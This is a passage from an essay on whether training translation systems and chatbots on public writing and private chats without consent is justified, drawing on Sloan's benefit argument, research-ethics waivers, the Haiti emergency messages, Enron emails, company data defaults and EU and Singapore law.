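The licensed model may even be exploitative. A company that makes a million separate offers, knowing that no single refusal can stop it, is using the writers' weak position to get their text cheaply. So the vulnerability account of exploitation, which fitted the novelist badly when the developer took her books without asking, fits her much better when the developer makes her an offer.

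If the writers bargained together, they could turn down anything under $2,000 each, and the company would have to pay at least $2 billion or do without their work. British authors seem to like the idea. About 81% of the 13,574 who answered a survey by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society would welcome a collective licence for AI training, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*. The society exists to collect such fees, so it has an interest in that answer.

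Collective bargaining also has limits. The company could turn instead to authors in another country or to books that are out of copyright. Writers in a small language, or in a specialism that few others cover, would have more leverage than novelists in English. And an agreement pays only its members, so a copywriter who never published anything online would lose her commissions and get nothing, as Kaufman foresaw.

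A writer can also object that she had no chance to refuse to help build the system. This complaint doesn't depend on bargaining power, because refusing would have kept her from taking part even if it couldn't stop the system from being built. Many people care about this in other settings. Someone may decline a job at an arms manufacturer, for example, knowing that the firm will soon hire someone else. For such a person, a right to refuse is worth having even if it never saves a job. It would have been worth just as much to a translator whose agency trained a system on her sentences.

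## Can a large public benefit make up for missing consent?

Someone who defends training translation systems without consent can admit that writers had a claim to be asked and still argue that cheap translation was worth overriding it. Chatbot developers who make the same argument have to show that their systems do enough good. In *Is it okay?*, the novelist Sloan (2025) tried to weigh the benefits against that claim for language models in general.

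### Sloan's argument

Sloan begins by rejecting the defenders' favourite argument, that training is like human learning, because no human reader could answer requests from a million people at once. He also rejects the critics' favourite argument, copyright, which he considers so flawed that a victory based on it would be "thin". He sets aside fair use and the public domain as well, because both assume that somebody is using only part of the common stock of writing, and the developers used nearly all of it.

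The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. Language models need what Sloan calls "Everything", meaning all the writing that one can reach online and probably some pirated text too. A model trained only on Shakespeare would be a brittle imitator of Shakespeare.
2. Much of a model's value comes from Everything. Sloan's own estimate is about 90%, with software and chips supplying the rest, but he would accept half.
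3. Nothing can replace it. Sloan expects that a company that spent $10 billion commissioning a new internet's worth of text would be disappointed, because an email written to train a model lacks something that a real email has.
4. Whether this use of Everything is acceptable therefore depends on what the models do. If they mainly produce writing that crowds out human writing, it is not. If they help to cure a host of diseases, it is.

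Sloan then applies the argument to particular uses:

| Use | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image generators | Probably not okay | They only make more images |
| General models such as Claude | Probably okay | People use them for many things besides producing text |
| Translation | A "compelling" case | It might justify using everyone's writing even without scientific breakthroughs |
| Programming | Okay, and basically settled | Code is a means to other things, and people who share it have long expected surprising reuse |

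He means translation by language models, so he is counting it as a benefit of chatbots, not contrasting it with them. An older translation system would presumably pass the same test.

In the essay, Sloan never asks whether any particular writer agreed. Sloan treats the claim as belonging to everyone collectively, and so hopes that any scientific benefits will flow back to everyone. But a writer who says "you should have asked me" has an individual complaint, which a public benefit doesn't obviously answer.

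Downes (2025), in a post also called *Is it okay?*, questioned the other half of Sloan's argument by asking whether replacing the whole creative industry with AI might be good. If it were, Sloan's main reason for saying no would disappear, but the writers would still not have consented to the training.

### Had the benefit arrived by late 2026?

In February 2025 Sloan put the chance of "super science" between 10% and 50%. He expected that within a few years either scientists would report "real undeniable glimmers" of it or there would still be only visions.

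In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, so its proof is more than a glimmer of benefit. But Sloan's doubts were mostly about the "friction of the real physical world", and a proof needs no laboratory or patients. Sloan (2026), writing about the announcement, picked out the phrase "proven, but not yet understood" as a sign of the times, and much of the benefit is still to come even for mathematicians.

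Progress in medicine is less dramatic but closer to what Sloan had in mind. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested AI in breast screening. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. But developers train this kind of software on X-ray images, not blogs and novels, so its success does little to justify using everyone's writing.

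If the condition is that language models help to cure a host of diseases, they had not met it by the end of 2026. Sloan also states a weaker condition, that an application *might* deliver a profound public good. Language models already met that one before Alpöge's proof, which only made such a good more likely. The weaker condition is hard to fail because a company can always say that the cures are on their way. Sloan sees this danger and calls the claim both true and "convenient".

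The odds matter less than they seem to. Suppose that training does writers an amount of harm H whatever happens, and that with probability p it also produces a benefit B. On average the gamble pays if

B > H / p

If the benefit has a 10% chance of happening, it has to be more than ten times as large as the harm, and at 50% more than twice as large. A cure for most cancers would be large enough in both cases, and probably at 1% too.

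This calculation compares training without consent with no training at all, but developers could instead have left out the people who refused. In Longpre and colleagues' audit, sites that barred AI or archiving crawlers supplied only 5% to 7% of the text by April 2024. If a model trained on the rest would have been nearly as good, developers can cite only the small difference between the two models to defend ignoring the refusals. That difference would be larger if the best writers were the most likely to refuse. Sloan's claim that nothing can replace Everything doesn't settle the matter, because a model can depend on the whole body of text without depending on any particular twentieth of it.

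### Benefits that nobody foresaw

Whether an action is justified depends on what the person had reason to expect at the time, not on what happened to follow. If your neighbour takes your car for a joyride, comes across an injured cyclist and drives him to hospital, you may be glad that he was there. But he still wronged you by taking the car, because he didn't know about the cyclist when he took it. If he had heard the crash and taken the car to help, you could hardly blame him.

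Google's translation researchers in 2007 resemble the neighbour who heard the crash, because they knew what they were building and roughly whom it would help. The people who trained language models around 2020 could reasonably expect some useful applications, but could not have told a writer which disease or theorem her work would help with. The proof of November 2026 can't justify what they did. It does bear on future training runs, since each is a new decision, made with better evidence of both the benefits and the harm, including the lost work.

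Benefits that arrive late are more relevant to someone deciding whether to use an existing model. The web-development blog CSS IRL interpreted Sloan's question as being about this personal choice. The cyclist can accept the lift to hospital without approving of how the driver got the car, and Marta can use a chatbot to translate a letter and still believe its developer should have asked her first.

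### When one model does both

Sloan considers a future in which language models cure cancer and also destroy the market for human writing. He would accept it on balance, because artists will find new forms. But we have to accept the harm only if we can't get the benefit without it. A factory that makes a life-saving drug should not pour its waste into the river when it could afford a filter, however many lives the drug saves.

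By the same reasoning, a model's benefits as a translator could justify training it without justifying the sale of ten thousand machine-written books. A developer can limit how much text each customer produces if it runs the model on its own servers, but it gives up most of that control if it lets people download the model. Separating the uses is also difficult because nobody can list in advance what a general-purpose model will do.

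Machine translation can crowd out human writing too. People who write in less widely used languages compete for readers with large numbers of machine translations. Professional translators, whose translations are also human writing, have lost work. Under Sloan's rule, these losses count against machine translation, though they may be small compared with the benefit to people who can now read what they couldn't before.

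### An overridden claim is still a claim

People who think in terms of rights object that a benefit to others doesn't cancel what a person is owed. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. She acts permissibly, but most people think she should pay for the furniture afterwards. If her need had cancelled the owner's claim, she would owe nothing.

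On this view, even if a system is very useful, its developers still owe the writers something, perhaps payment or at least acknowledgment. Sloan's hope that the benefits will return to everyone looks like a form of repayment. It works fairly well for Marta, who gets free translations of her blog posts, but badly for a copywriter whose share of the benefit is worth less than the job she lost.

The hiker also had excuses that developers lack. She would otherwise have died, she couldn't reach the owner, and she burned only what she needed. Developers faced no such emergency in 2007 or 2020. A strict defender of rights would say that only an emergency can override a claim, and that no number of small conveniences amounts to an emergency. Sloan has some sympathy with this view, since he says he wouldn't sacrifice just anything for scientific progress.

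### Waiving consent in research

Research ethics offers developers a better precedent than the hiker, because it allows some studies to go ahead without consent when there is no emergency. As Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues explain, a committee may waive consent for a study that has social value and minimal risk if getting consent is impractical. The American rules are more detailed. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the US health department, an ethics board has to find that:

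1. The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
2. Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the work with the identities removed.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare.
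5. Whenever appropriate, the participants will get further information afterwards.

The American conditions for waiving consent don't include social value, and a committee that does require it requires low risk as well. A study that might cure cancer still can't use this waiver if it exposes people to serious harm. The waiver therefore gives little support to Sloan's bargain, in which a very large benefit makes up for wrecking people's livelihoods. It supports the more modest argument that a useful project may go ahead without asking people it hardly affects.

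Legally, the American rule would not have required anyone to get consent for training on Marta's blog. It covers research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate, and a public blog isn't private information. Its conditions can still serve as a moral test for training on public text:

| Condition | Translation system | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Met for most bloggers, doubtful for translators | Met for most bloggers, doubtful for copywriters and for authors whose books it can reproduce |
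| Impracticable without a waiver | Met for asking everyone, not for leaving out those who refuse | The same |
| No needless identities | Mostly irrelevant to public text | The same |
| No harm to rights and welfare | Doubtful for translators | Doubtful for a wider range of writers |
| Information afterwards | Hardly met: a note in Google's privacy policy by 2018 | Hardly met: many writers learned from journalists |
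| Social value | Met | Met for some uses |

For both machine translation and AI training, the public benefit can make up for not getting an ordinary blogger's consent, though not for failing to tell her. The benefit may not make up for missing consent from the people these technologies compete with. A defender could reply that losing work to a new machine is an ordinary risk of life, but fewer people have had to compete with a machine made from their own work.

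The condition about rights can't include the right to be asked, because every waiver of consent would then violate it. It therefore covers only what else writers lose, and doesn't tell us whether they have a right to be asked before their public text is used.

Laurijssen and colleagues found the word "impractical" unclear, and here it could apply either to asking everyone for consent or to leaving out those who had refused. No developer could have written to every blogger, but leaving out those who had refused was much easier. Under the American rule, if someone has declined to give broad consent to future research on her identifiable private information, a board may not waive her consent to that research. The rule would not have governed the JW300 magazines, but the outcome there was similar. The Jehovah's Witnesses refused, and the good that translation systems for African languages might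 do did not change their answer.

A possible compromise comes from the rules for stored tissue. The journalist O'Donnell explains that under international guidelines, researchers who want to keep left-over tissue for future studies may use an "informed opt-out" instead of consent, which means that people are told about the plan first and can refuse. The equivalent for writing on the web would be a notice that writers actually see and a way to refuse that developers respect. Neither translation researchers nor chatbot developers gave most writers both.

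A waiver must also come from someone independent. Developers of translation systems and chatbots usually decided for themselves that the benefit was large enough. The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* tell committees to reject trials that merely aim to position a product in the market. Training a chatbot is not a marketing trial, but an independent committee is much better placed than a company to judge the social value of the company's product.

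### Emergency messages from Haiti

After the earthquake of 12 January 2010, people in Haiti could text 4636, a free number, to ask for help. Most wrote in Haitian Creole, which few foreign rescuers could read. About 2,000 volunteers translated the messages online and located the senders on maps. *Crisis MT* (Lewis, Munro and Vogel, 2011) puts the total at about 80,000 messages. Munro had coordinated the translation.

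The following year, the organisers of a research competition removed names and phone numbers from the messages and released 17,192 sentences, with the volunteers' translations, to train translation systems (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2011, *Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*). They used another 1,274 messages to test the systems. Their account of preparing the data does not mention asking the senders for permission.

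The messages were valuable because they were real. People wrote in a hurry, with abbreviations and inconsistent spellings. Hewavitharana, Bach and colleagues had to build a system to standardise the spelling (*CMU Haitian Creole-English Translation System for WMT 2011*, 2011). Systems usually scored 4 points lower on BLEU, which compares their output with human translations, when translating the original messages instead of tidied versions. Like Sloan's real emails, such messages would be very hard to commission.

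The organisers asked researchers to remember that the people who sent the messages were victims of a disaster, and to use the messages mainly to improve the response to future crises. Researchers had to request access, and WMT's *Featured Translation Task* (2011) warned that some personal details might remain. But the organisers kept addresses in to help people developing mapping software. A message that gives an address and says who has died can identify a family even without names.

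The benefit was large, but most of it came from the volunteers. First responders said the volunteers' work helped save hundreds of lives, and it would have done so even if nobody had trained a machine on the messages. Callison-Burch and colleagues report that Microsoft built a Haitian Creole translator in less than five days, partly from this data. The message service did not use the translator directly. Lewis and colleagues examined 200 texts that people had entered into the translator and judged about 5% of them to be related to relief work, though they thought the true share was probably higher.

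The 2011 release was meant to help in later disasters. Lewis and colleagues argued that messages from one crisis should be kept because they would help translation systems in the next. This hope was sensible, but the benefit was much less certain than the rescues. Research with the messages continued for some time, and the SFU Natural Language Lab (2013) announced a talk about it two years after the release.

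A message to an emergency line closely fits the American definition of private information, because the sender gives it for a specific purpose and reasonably expects it not to become public. UCSF's guidance for researchers, *Waiving Informed Consent*, mentions that waivers are also possible in emergency care. Similar reasoning would excuse Microsoft's engineers in January 2010, but not the organisers of a competition a year later, who had time to consider the ordinary conditions for a waiver.

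The project met some of those conditions. It had social value, and the people most likely to gain from a Haitian Creole translator were Haitians. Removing names lowered the risk, but keeping the addresses raised it again and did little to improve translation, since invented addresses would have worked nearly as well.

The organisers could have arranged a text to the senders in Haitian Creole, explaining the plan and inviting them to reply "no". The service had their phone numbers, and the Thomson Reuters Foundation had surveyed 400 people who received information through it. Some numbers would have belonged to new people by then, and some people would have found the reminder painful. But the senders were unlikely to learn of the plan any other way. Volunteers in Boston had put about 3,000 of the messages on a public map, and only two of fifteen senders interviewed afterwards had heard of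 the map.

The benefit can excuse the organisers for not getting a signed form from every sender. But they could have removed the addresses and told people about the project while doing almost as much good, so the benefit doesn't excuse their failure to do either.

Now suppose a developer adds the same messages to a chatbot's training text. The chatbot might translate Haitian Creole better than any system in the competition, and so help more Haitians. But it could also repeat a sender's address to a stranger who asks about the earthquake, which a translation system is much less likely to do. The organisers had also asked researchers to use the messages for future crises, and most uses of the chatbot would have nothing to do with those.

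## Are private conversations a separate case?

Marta's question to the chatbot about money and her divorce is more like the messages from Haiti than like her blog post. She wrote it to get help, not for the public to read. Kaufman's comparison with human learning, one of the better defences of training on people's text, is about published work, so it doesn't apply here.

The company could reply that she chose to tell it, and that a chatbot can't answer a question it never receives. People in many professions learn from what clients tell them. A doctor who has treated a hundred cases of a disease is better at treating the next one, and she didn't need the earlier patients' consent to learn from treating them. But she would ask before giving a patient's file to her students. Training on chats resembles the doctor's learning if the system learns only which kinds of answer people find helpful,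 but it is more like passing on the file if a reviewer reads the conversation or the model memorises parts of it.

### What people tell a chatbot

People have to explain their situation to get useful advice. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of chatbot companies' privacy policies, gives the example of someone with HIV. The diagnosis is already sensitive, but in a conversation about his health he may also explain that he caught the virus by injecting drugs.

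Suppose Marta tells a chatbot about the gambling debts of her husband, who has never used it. On Manson's account, her consent can waive only what the company owes to her, so her husband would still have a claim even if she agreed to training. It would be absurd to make companies ask everyone their users mention, and people discuss their spouses with friends and counsellors without permission. But they count on the listener to be discreet. The company owes the husband similar discretion, so it should remove whatever identifies him before it trains on the chat or shows it to a reviewer.

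Of the six companies that King and colleagues examined, only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and addresses from users' chats before training. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told journalists that they routinely saw information identifying users, and the journalists identified at least one person from the material. Removing names doesn't always prevent identification, because a district may have only one beekeeper whose husband has gambling debts.

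Children can't legally consent, so a company can't get their consent by leaving a setting switched on. King and colleagues concluded that four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats, but the evidence for the four varies:

| Company | Policy on teenagers' chats in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | Trained on them only if the teenager opted in |
| Meta, OpenAI | Allowed accounts from the age of 13 and did not exclude them from training |
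| Amazon | Unclear: the study's text has it accepting teenagers, but its table does not |
| Microsoft | Accepted teenagers but did not train on chats from logged-in users under 18 |
| Anthropic | Barred under-18s, without checking ages |

The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI train on teenagers' conversations because the companies' policies don't exclude them. Microsoft's policy suggests that a company can offer teenagers a chatbot without training on what they tell it, so the other companies can't easily claim that such training is necessary.

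Someone who talks to a chatbot every night about her divorce also has more to lose by leaving it than someone who translates a letter once a month. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all offered chatbots that remember details from earlier conversations, so she would have to start again elsewhere. If consent fails when an offer unfairly removes a person's options, her dependence matters most where she can refuse training only by giving up the service, and much less where she can opt out and keep talking. King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out of training at Meta or Amazon.

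### The defaults in 2025 and 2026

King and colleagues read 28 documents from the six companies, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention AI training. The researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon might keep and review users' conversations to improve its AI models. Anthropic was still asking users to opt in that May, and the researchers counted it only because it changed its terms before the study came out.

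Users would have had trouble finding any of this out. OpenAI had spread its rules over at least six documents. Most of the companies emailed customers about substantial changes to the main privacy policy, but not about changes to the more specific pages linked from it.

In July 2025 Anthropic was the only one of seven developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025) that did not train on ordinary users' chats by default. At the end of August it announced that it was "giving users the choice" to let it train on their chats. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, existing users of its free and individual paid plans would see a pop-up and had until 8 October to decide. After that date they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. If they allowed training, Anthropic would keep their new and resumed chats for five years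 instead of 30 days.

Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic could now train on chats unless the user disabled the setting. The German technology site Heise headlined its report *Opt-out required*. Both descriptions are accurate, because users did get a choice and Anthropic had preset the option that suited it. But Stanford University (2025) was unfair to call the change "quiet", since Anthropic had emailed its users and shown them a pop-up window.

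By late 2026, AI tools commonly trained on users' data by default. AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, last updated on 2 December, lists 15 of 27 tools as doing so, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Barrett (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots trained on consumers' conversations by default. The checker lists Microsoft's Copilot as not training by default, but James (2026) included it in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses. The sources may differ because consumer and business versions often have different terms.

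On a page about how it collects text from the web, Apple had said that it did not use "private personal data or user interactions" to train its foundation models, the general models behind its AI features. In September 2026 it began asking users for permission to train on such data. *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026) reports that people who turn on the new Siri see a screen with two buttons, "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now". An article quoted in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) correctly calls this a reversal. But Apple at least trains only on the data of people who choose to share it.

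### Can a default setting yield consent?

Silence can count as consent, as it does for Simmons's chairman, if people know that someone is asking. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in Britain who used chatbots at least once a month. About three quarters had already heard that companies might train on chats, but only 61 people knew that they could opt out, and 15 had done so. That left 196 people who had not opted out. If the 15 were among the 61 who knew, the share of the 196 who could have decided to stay in is

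(61 − 15) / 196 ≈ 23%

The other 77% didn't know they had a choice. A company that treats every unchanged setting as consent therefore counts a large majority of people as agreeing when they never gave an answer.

Many of them might have said yes if asked. Of the ten scenarios in the survey, training worried people least, and 74% were not at all or only slightly concerned about it. But 36% believed that opting out would also remove what the model had already learned from their data, and almost half expected the same within days of deleting their chat history. People who think they can take their words back have less reason to worry about sharing them, so their lack of concern is weaker evidence than it seems that they would agree to training.

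Anthropic's pop-up was better than a setting buried in a menu, because existing users had to respond to it to keep using Claude. But the company can't tell users who wanted to help from those who pressed the button to get back to work. Two equally prominent buttons with no preset answer would at least have made users choose, and a company that believes its users want to help would lose little by asking that way.

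The wording of a setting matters too. OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues consider a way to make people feel guilty for refusing. That seems too harsh if the chats do improve the model, since a company is entitled to mention a true benefit. The better criticism is that the label mentions the benefit but not the risks.

Even when a user turns training off, Anthropic may still process chats that it flags for safety review or that the user reports as feedback, as Wheeler notes. The exception for flagged chats existed even when Anthropic used an opt-in rule. This exception doesn't need the user's consent, because the checks protect other people, and someone planning a fraud shouldn't be able to veto them. That reasoning supports reviewing the chat and using it to train systems that detect fraud, but it doesn't support every other use of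 the chat.

Feedback is a more doubtful exception. If Marta gets bad advice about her divorce and clicks thumbs-down, she means to complain about the answer. She may not realise that she is also supplying training data, which Anthropic keeps for five years.

Anthropic lets users switch the setting off at any time and promises not to use deleted chats in later training, but neither changes a model that has already been trained. Users need to know this before they agree, but more than a third of Malki and colleagues' respondents misunderstood it.

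The five-year retention period makes this more serious. Heise reports that Anthropic explained the period by saying that models released in 2025 had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, and that consistent data over longer periods makes models more predictable. Five years is long enough for two or three such cycles, so something Marta typed in a bad week in October 2025 could help train a model that nobody had planned when she agreed.

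### Text typed into a translator

The right comparison for Marta's chat is the text people type into translation services, much of which is also private. People translate medical letters, contracts and messages from relatives because they need to understand them, and they can't always leave out the sensitive parts.

Google Translate automatically saves signed-in users' translations, according to Google's *Find & manage Translate history*. An article from the American Translators Association warned that Google's general terms let it use people's content to improve its services, which the writer took to include Translate. DeepL trains on text from its free translator and from the free version of Write, a tool that rewrites people's own prose, so its training data may include drafts of their letters.

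King and colleagues complain that chatbot companies have created a "two-tiered system", in which business customers' chats stay out of training by default while ordinary users have to opt out. Translation companies do much the same. When subscribers to DeepL's paid writing tool submit a text, DeepL deletes it after returning the improved version. Google holds its Cloud Translation customers' text in memory only briefly.

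In one case, a translation company's efforts to learn from users' text left that text exposed to the whole web. In September 2017 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that anyone could use an ordinary search to find internal documents from Statoil, Norway's state oil company. Quartz's *If you value your privacy, be careful with online translation tools* reports that employees had pasted contracts, plans for job cuts and dismissal letters into the free service at Translate.com. Slator ran its own searches and found a doctor's emails to a drug company about tax and an investment bank's report on a member of staff, including names and phone numbers.

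The company had put the texts online so that volunteers could correct the machine translations and improve its algorithm. It stopped using volunteers in 2015, but search engines had indexed some of the pages. Statoil asked on 31 August 2017 for its documents to be taken down, but NRK could still find some of them three days later.

Translate.com defended itself by pointing to a notice on its homepage: "All translations will be sent to our community to improve accuracy." It also warned in its terms that anything users submitted might become public. Despite these warnings, hardly anyone would say that an employee who pasted in a colleague's dismissal letter had consented to its publication, and the colleague certainly hadn't. Anyone who finds the notice inadequate should object equally when a chatbot company relies on a paragraph in its privacy policy.

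Maria Burud, a vice president at Translate.com, apologised but told Quartz that people using any free online service "really need to be extremely careful". That is sensible advice for users, but it doesn't protect the people they write about. Nav, Norway's welfare agency, has admitted that it may have put benefit applicants' foreign-language documents into public translation tools without any agreement to protect their data. The applicants had no say in which software the agency used. Nav reported itself to the data protection authority and stopped using the tools.

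Chatbot companies have exposed users' text in a similar way. OpenAI let search engines index conversations that ChatGPT users had shared with someone else, then dropped the feature after a public backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon also opened shared Nova chats to search engines, with the user's name removed.

The complaints in 2017 were mainly about exposure, and few people seem to have minded that their letters might improve a translator. But the Oslo Stock Exchange blocked its employees from using both Translate.com and Google Translate, although nobody had reported a leak from Google. It evidently thought that typing confidential text into a free translator was risky in itself. An exchange has market secrets to protect, so its decision suggests caution about such services more than a belief that translators need people's consent.

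### One letter, two services

Suppose Marta's husband has moved to Berlin and writes to her in German about their divorce. She pastes his letter into a free translator, then into a chatbot to ask how she should reply. The terms of four services show what may happen to the letter. The details for Apple come from its *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 2026, and Gemini's standard retention period comes from King and colleagues.

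| Service | When the company may train on the letter | How long it may keep the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepL's free translator | Whenever someone uses it | "A limited period of time" |
| Apple's Translate and Siri | Only if the user has opted in | Up to two years, longer for the few requests that staff review |
| Gemini | While "Keep activity" is on | 18 months unless the user changes it, up to three years for reviewed chats |
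| Claude | Unless the user turns training off | Five years, or 30 days with training off |

Translation services sometimes give people less control over training than AI assistants do. DeepL can train on the letter if it is translated with the free service, whereas a Claude user can refuse training and keep using Claude. Apple asks permission first for both of its products, but a single request covers Siri, Dictation and Translate, so Marta can't agree to help improve Translate but not Siri. She can keep some translations private by downloading the languages. According to Apple's *Translation & Privacy*, the phone then translates the text without sending it anywhere.

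The husband has the same claim whichever service Marta uses, because he wrote to her and neither company has asked him. If it is wrong for Anthropic to learn from his letter on the basis of a preset switch, it is hard to see why DeepL may learn from it without offering a switch at all. The consistency argument therefore has real force for private text, but it does little to defend chatbot companies, because its second premise, that the earlier practice was permissible, is much less plausible for a stranger's letters than for sentences on a public web page.

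The services still differ in how much they collect and what they might reveal. A translator takes the letter and returns it in another language, while a chatbot can ask what the marriage was like and whether there are children, so the company may end up with far more than the letter. A chatbot is also more likely than a translator to repeat a memorised passage to a stranger.

Translation and chatbot companies both tell people to leave private details out. DeepL forbids personal data in its free translator, and Google asks Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. When Marta translates, she can often replace her husband's name and the amounts of money and still understand the result. But she can't leave out the private details when she asks a chatbot whether she can afford to keep the business, because the answer depends on them. More than a third of the people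 Malki and colleagues surveyed used chatbots for personal or health matters. People who followed the warning for those uses would lose much of the help they wanted, so ignoring it is poor evidence that they agreed to anything.

These differences justify stricter safeguards for chatbots, such as removing identifying details and asking users' permission before training. Translation tools still shouldn't be exempt, since the husband's letter may be entered into either.

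### The Enron emails

Language researchers were using private messages without the writers' consent long before ChatGPT. In 2003 the US energy regulator published a collection of emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, as part of an investigation into electricity price manipulation. The version best known to researchers, which Carnegie Mellon University distributes, has about half a million messages from the mailboxes of some 150 people, most of them senior managers. It includes personal messages, some of them from friends and relatives who had never worked at Enron.

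Companies rarely let outsiders read their email, so the Enron emails became one of the few large collections of real messages that anyone could download. Researchers used them to build spam filters, sort messages into folders and study how people in an organisation communicate. In 2020 EleutherAI included them in The Pile, a collection of training text for language models that also contains film subtitles.

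Nobody had asked the people who wrote the emails for consent. Some employees later asked for messages to be removed, and the distributors removed them. But only people who knew the collection existed could opt out this way, and a manager's sister who had once written to him about a family quarrel probably did not know.

A defender of the researchers can reasonably say that the regulator had already published the emails, for a good public reason, and that a spam filter exposed nobody further. Still, publication by a regulator isn't permission from the writers. A company that trains on chats can't make the same defense, because Marta's conversation was not public and no investigation required anyone to release it.

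The excuse is also weaker for The Pile than for the spam filter, because a language model trained on the sister's message might repeat what she wrote, while the filter only classifies other messages as junk or not. She could reasonably have tolerated the filter and still object to the model.

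## Do laws ask for different permission for different uses?

Two areas of law govern when a company may put someone's text to a new use without asking. Data protection law covers information about people, such as that in the letter from Marta's husband, and copyright covers the wording of her blog post. These rules show how legislators and judges have answered a question very like the moral one, though a legal rule can't prove that something is right.

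### Personal data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 5 contains the principle of purpose limitation, and Article 6 lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one.

Suppose a translation company and a chatbot company each collected users' text only to answer them, and each later decided to train on it. The five factors might work out like this:

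| Factor in Article 6 | Letter pasted into a translator | Conversation with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since training improves the same service | Close, for the same reason |
| Setting and relationship | A customer and a company; the letter's author is a stranger to it | A customer and a company, though some users confide in the chatbot |
| Kind of data | Whatever is in the letter | Often health, money or family |
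| Consequences for the person | A stranger is unlikely ever to see a memorised passage | A stranger is somewhat more likely to see one |
| Safeguards | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |

A chatbot does slightly worse than a translation system on the GDPR's test of whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose. However, a chatbot company that removed names from letters could pass the test, while a translation company that kept the letters whole would fail. Article 5 also treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, provided there are safeguards, so a university can reuse data more easily than a business can, whether it is building a chatbot or a translation system.

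Companies can often avoid the compatibility test by naming training as a purpose from the start, as DeepL and Google do. They still need one of six legal grounds for using the data, such as consent or "legitimate interests", which Google relies on for typed Gemini chats in the EU. To use legitimate interests, a company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. Those people can object, so in practice this ground resembles an opt-out. Legitimate interests are not enough for health data and other especially sensitive data, which usually require explicit consent unless the person has plainly made the information public.

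In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion accepting that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI models. It gave a chatbot that assists users as an example of such an interest. But regulators have to judge each case, and much depends on what people could reasonably expect. Relevant facts include whether the data was public, where the developer got it, what the model might later do, and whether people knew their data was online. A blogger in 2010 could hardly have expected her posts to train a translation model or a chatbot, though today she might expect both. A translation model, however, has far fewer possible later uses.

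The Board also said that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. To treat a model as anonymous, its developer has to show that anyone using reasonable means would be very unlikely to get personal data out of it. This should be easier for a translation model than for a chatbot that answers questions about people.

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the legitimate-interests test and refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. In a preliminary ruling, the court found that Meta had a legitimate interest it could not pursue as effectively by less intrusive means. It gave weight to the fact that the posts were public and that users could object. The court did not have to decide whether users agreed, so its ruling is consistent with noyb's finding that few German users wanted the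 training.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing into the GDPR that developers may rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI systems. The proposal covers AI in general, so it would apply equally to translation software and chatbots.

### Singapore's rule for generative AI

Singapore does distinguish by technology. On 20 July 2026 its Personal Data Protection Commission issued guidelines on personal data in generative AI. A company that needs consent for large-scale training must expressly mention the training in its notice, and a general reference to "new product development" isn't enough, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The guidelines are advisory, but they interpret a binding law.

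For "traditional" AI, companies could rely on general notices, according to GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity?*. The new guidelines encourage companies to state which data they use, how they use it, and how customers can opt out or withdraw consent. Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes mandatory notification when firms use personal data for AI training* that the Commission wanted to prevent companies from using customers' data to train "completely unforeseen services such as financial profiling".

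It isn't obvious whether a neural translator counts as generative. It does generate text, but the Commission's reason hardly applies to it, because someone who gives text to a translator can foresee that the company might use the text to improve translation. The reason fits general-purpose models much better, and is close to the argument that people can give more informed consent to a system with one use.

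The rule about notices also makes no difference where Singapore's law requires no consent, as with publicly available data. A login page or paywall does not by itself make data private, according to BritCham Singapore's *Singapore’s PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of Personal Data* (2026). Companies have to consider the facts, including the barrier's purpose. They could train both systems on Marta's blog post without her consent, but would need to give her a specific notice to use her chat about the divorce.

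### Copying that nobody reads

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it. Purpose and market effect usually decide the case.

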